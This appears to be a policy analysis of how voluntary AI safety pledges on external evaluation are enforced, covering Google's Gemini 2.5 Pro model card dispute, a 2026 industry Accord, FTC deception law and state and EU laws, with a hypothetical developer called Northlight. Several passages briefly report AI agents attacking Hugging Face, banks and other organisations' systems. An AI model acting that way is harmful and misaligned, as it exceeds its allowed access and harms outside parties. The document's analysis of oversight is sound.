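Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is its name for a system card. Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and Google didn't answer the question in its statement. Google published a short model card about a month after the release.

On 29 August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, in a letter, of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) cited Google's promises to test models "before deploying" them, to provide "public transparency", and to disclose "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part. The lawmakers complained that the model card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories,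 and PauseAI UK, the campaign group behind the letter, now lists 63.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. According to a summary of TIME's report, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, the spokesperson also said that Google had shared the model with UK AISI and other outside testers. But TIME confirmed that UK AISI didn't have the model before its deployment. Both statements can be true if Google shared the model with UK AISI after releasing it.

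Much of the dispute was about the word "deploying". Google had labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". The lawmakers argued that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, which would mean that Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro a month before it published anything about safety tests. This is the more natural meaning, since an attacker can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. But the passages quoted in the letter don't define the word or set a date for publishing test results.

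The lawmakers' best argument was probably that the words "how, if at all" required Google to give an explanation whether or not outsiders were involved, and Google didn't give one in April when a journalist asked directly. Google could reply that the clause concerns its general process and doesn't require it to name the testers of each model. A checker would have to mark the clause as broken on the lawmakers' reading, but might mark it as kept if it covers only the general process.

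The British government co-hosted the summit and could have helped by stating which reading it had in mind. When an MP asked in July 2025 for an assessment of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. She added that UK AISI was discussing with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, how to put their safety frameworks into practice (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

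The letter asked Google to define deployment, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and name the agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each model, with exact dates. Disclosure of the names had improved by June 2026, since the Index lists three outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the Index still doesn't show whether they finished testing before Google's staff were using the model widely.

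### Progress towards the 31 December deadline

The Accord's first deadline hasn't passed, so hiring an auditor should be marked "not due". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December, covers what the six companies agreed together but doesn't describe any company's progress.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI don't appear to have named an auditor yet. Google and Meta could ask one of the firms that already test their models, but that firm would also have to assess the company's controls, as the Accord requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced embedded evaluators, whose work may also need to expand to cover controls.

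Anyone looking for announcements should search under more than one name. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the Accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

From 1 January, a checker can ask four questions about each company:

- Has it named its auditor?
- Has the auditor confirmed the appointment and the date of the contract?
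- Does the contract cover the company's controls, monitoring and detection?
- What other business do the two have with each other?

If a company announces only that it has "engaged a leading firm", it has left all four questions unanswered. If it announces nothing, the checker shouldn't mark the hiring milestone as broken, because that milestone doesn't require an announcement. The milestone on the process for internal controls does require one, so a company that has published nothing about that process by 1 January will have broken its promise.

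## Who can enforce a voluntary pledge

The Accord names no penalty for a company that breaks its promise and, as the National Law Review noted, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Any consequence would have to come from political pressure or from laws that apply to companies' public promises.

### The White House task force

President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, saying he had formed it following the Accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the White House had released at the time gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge.

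The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, until 12 February 2027. Most of what the public knows about the charter comes from the press. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report's subjects include standards for advanced models, cybersecurity, civil liberties and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The group will also consider whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group has asked the president's science advisers to examine AI risk, including "model control and accountability".

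*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord. The task force's leaders have also warned AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But nothing reported about the charter gives the group power to back that warning by fining a company, demanding its documents or stopping a release. The group didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

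Some of the task force's members have enforcement powers in their own jobs. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate companies and take them to court. Emil Michael, another vice chair, is a senior official at the Defense Department, which can put conditions in its contracts. The task force may therefore matter most as a place where these officials decide whether to use these powers. The working group could also do something useful without any power: on 1 January, it could ask each company for its auditor's name and the date of the contract, and publish the answers.

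### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said more modestly that it "sets forth expectations" (The Pulse of NH, 2026, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*).

Failing to meet an expectation can have informal consequences, which Bovens counted as part of accountability. If a signatory openly broke the Accord, the president could criticise it on television, its engineers could leave, and a bank about to buy its model could choose a competitor's.

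However, somebody has to notice the breach first, and the Accord lets companies keep their audit reports private. Political pressure also depends on which companies the government likes. An official could attack an unpopular company over a missed deadline and ignore a friendly one that never hired an auditor. This worry is plausible, since Anthropic warned prospective investors that it would probably remain subject to disproportionate government scrutiny (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

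### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. No law required Northlight to promise an outside evaluation, but if it misleads customers about one, the FTC can act. The FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception sets out three elements:

- There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
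- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. Two of its older cases closely resemble the situation of an AI company with a voluntary pledge.

#### Google Buzz

Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail in 2010. The FTC alleged in 2011 that Google had used Gmail customers' information for a purpose they hadn't agreed to, contrary to its own privacy policy. It also alleged that Google had falsely told the public it complied with the US-EU Safe Harbor, a voluntary set of privacy principles for companies.

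Google settled by agreeing to run a privacy programme and have outsiders audit it every two years for 20 years. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the settlement order by misleading people who used Apple's Safari browser. One of those charges concerned another voluntary code, from an advertising industry body.

As with the Safe Harbor, companies joined the Accord by choice and announced it publicly. But unlike the Accord, the Safe Harbor had fairly specific principles, and its designers expected the FTC to enforce it.

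#### TRUSTe

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and it told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The company paid $200,000 and accepted new record-keeping and reporting duties.

This case is a warning to evaluators because the FTC could pursue Northlight's auditor, as well as Northlight, if the auditor advertised quarterly tests of Heron and ran only one a year. The case also shows how long a missing check can go unnoticed, since visitors to the websites saw the same seal whether or not the check had been done.

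Both cases ended in settlements, so they show what the FTC is willing to charge but not whether a court would have agreed. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first ordinary deception under Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company risks large fines for violating it. Google's $22.5 million payment came more than two years after it launched Buzz.

### Testing a claim of "independent external evaluation"

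Suppose Northlight announces on Heron's sales page that "Heron's controls have passed independent external evaluation". The evaluator was Brightwater, a consultancy that Northlight had paid a year earlier to help design the same controls, including the rule that decides which activity raises a flag. The sales page omits this.

The statement would probably mislead a hospital, which would take "independent" to mean that the evaluator had no stake in the result. Brightwater did have a stake, because a bad report would have exposed faults in its own design. Northlight's best defence is that "independent" also commonly means a separate company, which Brightwater is, and that the Accord doesn't define the word. The FTC's policy statement weakens this defence because it makes a seller responsible for a false meaning that reasonable customers could take from a claim, even if another meaning is true.

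The hospital's reading of the claim would also have to be reasonable. It can't see Northlight's contracts, so it had no practical way to discover the earlier job. If Northlight had written "Brightwater, which helped design these controls, has now reviewed them" in the same place, the hospital couldn't complain. A disclosure on page 60 of the system card would help Northlight much less, since few buyers would see it.

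The FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material, and Northlight put this one on its sales page because it expected customers to care. If the hospital wrote in an email that it would buy only a model with an independent audit, the claim's materiality would be hard to dispute.

So the FTC would have a fairly good case, though a much weaker one if Northlight had described the same work more vaguely.

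| What Northlight announces | How strong the case would be |
| --- | --- |
| "We value external input on safety." | Very weak, because Northlight did get external input |
| "Heron's controls have had robust outside scrutiny." | Weak, because "robust" has no agreed meaning and Brightwater is an outsider |
| "Heron's controls have passed independent external evaluation." | Fairly strong, if customers take "independent" to exclude the firm that designed the controls |
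| "Our evaluator had no part in designing the controls it tested." | Very strong, because the contract with Brightwater proves it false |

Details that make a pledge more useful to customers also make it easier for the FTC to prove a breach, so companies have an incentive to make vague pledges or none at all. Deception law can punish false claims about evaluation, but it can't make a company commission an evaluation or say anything specific about it.

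The FTC would also find it harder to bring a case over a broken promise than over a false claim about the past. If a signatory announces in January that it has hired an auditor when it hasn't, it has made a false statement of fact. If it signed the Accord sincerely and then failed to find an auditor, it could argue that its statement was true when made. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company kept using the Accord in its marketing after missing the deadline.

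### The FTC investigation

The FTC is already examining what AI companies have told the public. On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, a senior official confirmed the investigation, which covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. It began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

It is less clear whether METR is a subject of the FTC's investigation. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, described the FTC as investigating a "prominent safety watchdog" as well as the AI developers. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report based on the same kind of official confirmation, listed METR among the organisations whose executives the FTC planned to compel to testify. That would not by itself make METR a subject, since investigators can question witnesses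 they do not suspect of anything.

The FTC sent its first formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. They cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which cited Axios. Curi reported that each demand is 50 pages long and also covers marketing materials. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but didn't name the companies.

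As of that report, the FTC had confirmed that it planned to question METR but hadn't publicly confirmed sending it a demand. It had said that more organisations would receive demands later. A newer announcement would be needed to show that the FTC has since questioned METR.

The investigation doesn't appear to concern the Accord, which came later. But the combination of marketing materials and internal records would let the FTC compare a company's claims about outside testing with what took place. The FTC can also obtain documents that evaluators aren't allowed to publish, because a private confidentiality agreement doesn't normally excuse a witness from a legal demand. However, developers may show an evaluator less if they expect the FTC to read its notes.

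Doubts about the FTC's independence are another reason for caution. The commission normally has five members from both parties, but it had only two, both Republicans, when a nominee for a third seat appeared before the Senate, according to *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*, a Reuters report published by Boursorama. Trump dismissed the two Democrats in 2025. Ferguson sits on the White House task force and, according to AI Central, has called the developers' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors. The investigation may still be justified, but a change in the president's opinion of a company could affect how hard the FTC pursues it.

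States can bring their own cases without the FTC's permission, so a company can't rely on one friendly regulator to protect it. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for alleged violations of consumer protection law. 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, a Bulgarian report citing Reuters, described a suit by California's attorney general and a criminal investigation in Arizona into AI agents that apparently got into banks.

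### Investors, customers and injured people

Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but investors can sue under securities law if a company misleads them about something important. Anthropic has filed a prospectus for a share sale. If a prospectus falsely claimed that independent experts had evaluated every major model, people who bought the shares could sue the company without proving that it intended to mislead them, though they would have to show that the claim was material. When a company's shares already trade, investors suing for securities fraud generally have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it.

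Vague wording also helps companies here, since American courts often dismiss claims about general phrases like "committed to safety" on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Risk warnings protect a company only if they are honest. If Northlight warned that its evaluator "could" find a serious weakness when the evaluator had already found one, the warning would be misleading.

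A large customer can enforce the promise most directly, by copying it into its contract. The hospital could require Northlight to have an evaluator with no other business ties test each version of Heron, and to refund the fee if it doesn't. The hospital would then have to prove only that Northlight broke the contract. A government department could do the same for everything it buys.

A pledge may also matter in a negligence lawsuit. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, pointed out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. If an attacker used Heron to break into the hospital, the hospital's lawyers could argue that Northlight was negligent because it skipped a check that six leading developers consider critical. A court could still decide that the check was unnecessary, or that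 skipping it didn't cause the break-in.

### What state and European laws add

Four laws go further than the Accord by turning some of its subject matter into legal duties.

| Law | Must the company use an outside evaluator? | What it adds to a pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No | Disclosure of outside evaluators' role, a ban on false statements, fines |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Similar transparency duties from 2027, with higher fines for repeat violations |
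| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A legal duty to have an independent audit |
| EU AI Act | Not always | A regulator that can evaluate models itself, and much larger fines |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing its catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how they manage them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including the first.

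If Northlight were large enough for SB 53 to apply, its claim about Brightwater could violate the law, since Heron's ability to carry out cyberattacks may well count as a catastrophic risk. Northlight could comply with the disclosure rule by reporting that no outsider took part. The words "how, if at all" in the Seoul commitments allow much the same answer, but under SB 53 a false answer can bring a penalty.

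SB 53 also gives companies an easy way to make a pledge enforceable. If Northlight copied the clauses suggested earlier into its safety framework, California law would require it to follow them. It could delete them later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company that refuses to put its pledge in its framework should be able to explain why.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, whereas a developer can comply with the California and New York laws without hiring an auditor. The California laws AB 1405 and SB 813 concern auditors and don't require developers to hire them.

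The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the company doesn't choose the evaluator. The EU Code's clause on evaluators is voluntary, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

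The Commission has begun to use these powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. So far it has only requested information, but it may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing Bloomberg. The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk.

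These fines aren't large enough to be a strong deterrent on their own. Northlight earns $3 million a day from Heron, so a $1 million fine costs it eight hours of sales. If Heron is its only product, the largest EU fine would be about $33 million, almost exactly what Northlight would lose by holding the release for eleven days, as in the earlier example. A company that cared only about money might therefore release early even under the EU Act, since regulators might never find out and rarely impose the maximum. The fines still matter because an investigation also brings legal costs, bad publicity and nervous customers.

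### The federal bills

Congress hasn't turned any of this into federal law. Senators blocked an AI bill on 29 September 2026, the same day the executives signed the Accord. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have a discussion draft dated 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The draft would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers. Audits would cover whether a developer obeys the law and whether its safety framework, monitoring and response to detected risks are adequate. Northlight's auditor would therefore have to check whether the monitoring system catches the split-up attack, as well as whether staff review flags on time.

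The standard for "adequate" is looser than it sounds, though, because risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Northlight could predict that Heron will save hospitals billions of dollars. The auditor would have to weigh this forecast against a small chance of a disaster, and two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

The draft also defines deployment in a way that would have helped in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, even if the model is labeled "experimental". But a company's internal use of its own model wouldn't count as deployment, even though such use has worried many evaluators this year.

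A proposed section titled "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development" could matter more than any of this. If Congress passed it, federal rules could replace state laws like SB 53 and the Illinois audit duty, depending on the final wording. A federal audit duty with a capable regulator could be better than several state laws with small fines, but replacing those laws with only a voluntary scheme would weaken enforcement. Until Congress acts, the state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

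### The dispute over voluntary and binding rules

Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The best argument for self-policing is that six rivals that disagree about how dangerous AI is accepted a common text, and they can change it at their next meeting if it works badly. A statute could take years to pass and just as long to correct. Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", because slower development could leave the United States exposed to its adversaries. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that he expects oversight to evolve through discussion, as in finance, where companies worked out risk models with regulators.

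Anthropic's agreement with METR supports this view, since it gives an evaluator more access than the California and New York laws require. But that is only one company, and public evidence showed that the companies that signed the 2023 commitments met only about half of the indicators on average. The comparison with finance supports writing rules together with the companies, but not leaving those rules without an enforcer. Banks help to design their risk models, but the Federal Reserve can examine a bank and penalise it if its controls are poor.

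Others would start with voluntary rules and make them law later. The Accord allows for this with the line "it may make sense to codify these steps". Dario Amodei stressed to reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reported. Nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier developer costs, how long it takes or which problems it tends to find. A year or two of voluntary audits could answer these questions, and legislators could then require what had worked. SB 53 followed roughly this path. Developers first published safety frameworks voluntarily, and California then made large developers publish and follow them.

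However, legislators can learn from a trial only if they see its results, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish any. It also sets no end date for the trial. The 2023 signatories also expected regulation to replace their commitments, and Congress still hasn't passed it. A law with a delayed start would deal with this better. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so companies have time to practise and know that the trial period will end.

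Critics who want binding duties now argue that companies are least likely to keep a promise when keeping it hurts their business. Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause unilaterally is evidence for this, even if its reasons were good. Those at risk also include outsiders such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to let OpenAI's agents practise on it. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster", according to AI Central. Hindustan Times reported that Trahan criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and that another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise.

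Factories in the Gujarat experiment had a legal duty to commission audits, but auditors still often falsely reported that the factories complied. The experiment therefore supports binding rules about who selects and pays the auditor more than it supports a simple requirement to have an auditor.

Other critics fear the rules themselves. AI Central worries that codifying the Accord would favour its signatories, because smaller developers would have to pay for committees and auditors that the large ones already have. The earlier estimate for a shared pool of evaluators, $5.6 million a year for each company, gives this some support. That is about 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 11% for one that earns $50 million, the revenue threshold for a "frontier developer" in the House draft.

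The true gap would probably be smaller, because a developer with one model needs fewer evaluations, and anyone who can pay to train a frontier model can pay for some testing. Legislators can also set a higher threshold, as SB 53 does by applying its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The fear would be more justified if a law copied the signatories' internal structure, for example by requiring a separate board committee, than if it required a competent outsider to test the model. Before turning the Accord into law, Congress could ask developers outside the six what each of its four layers would cost them.
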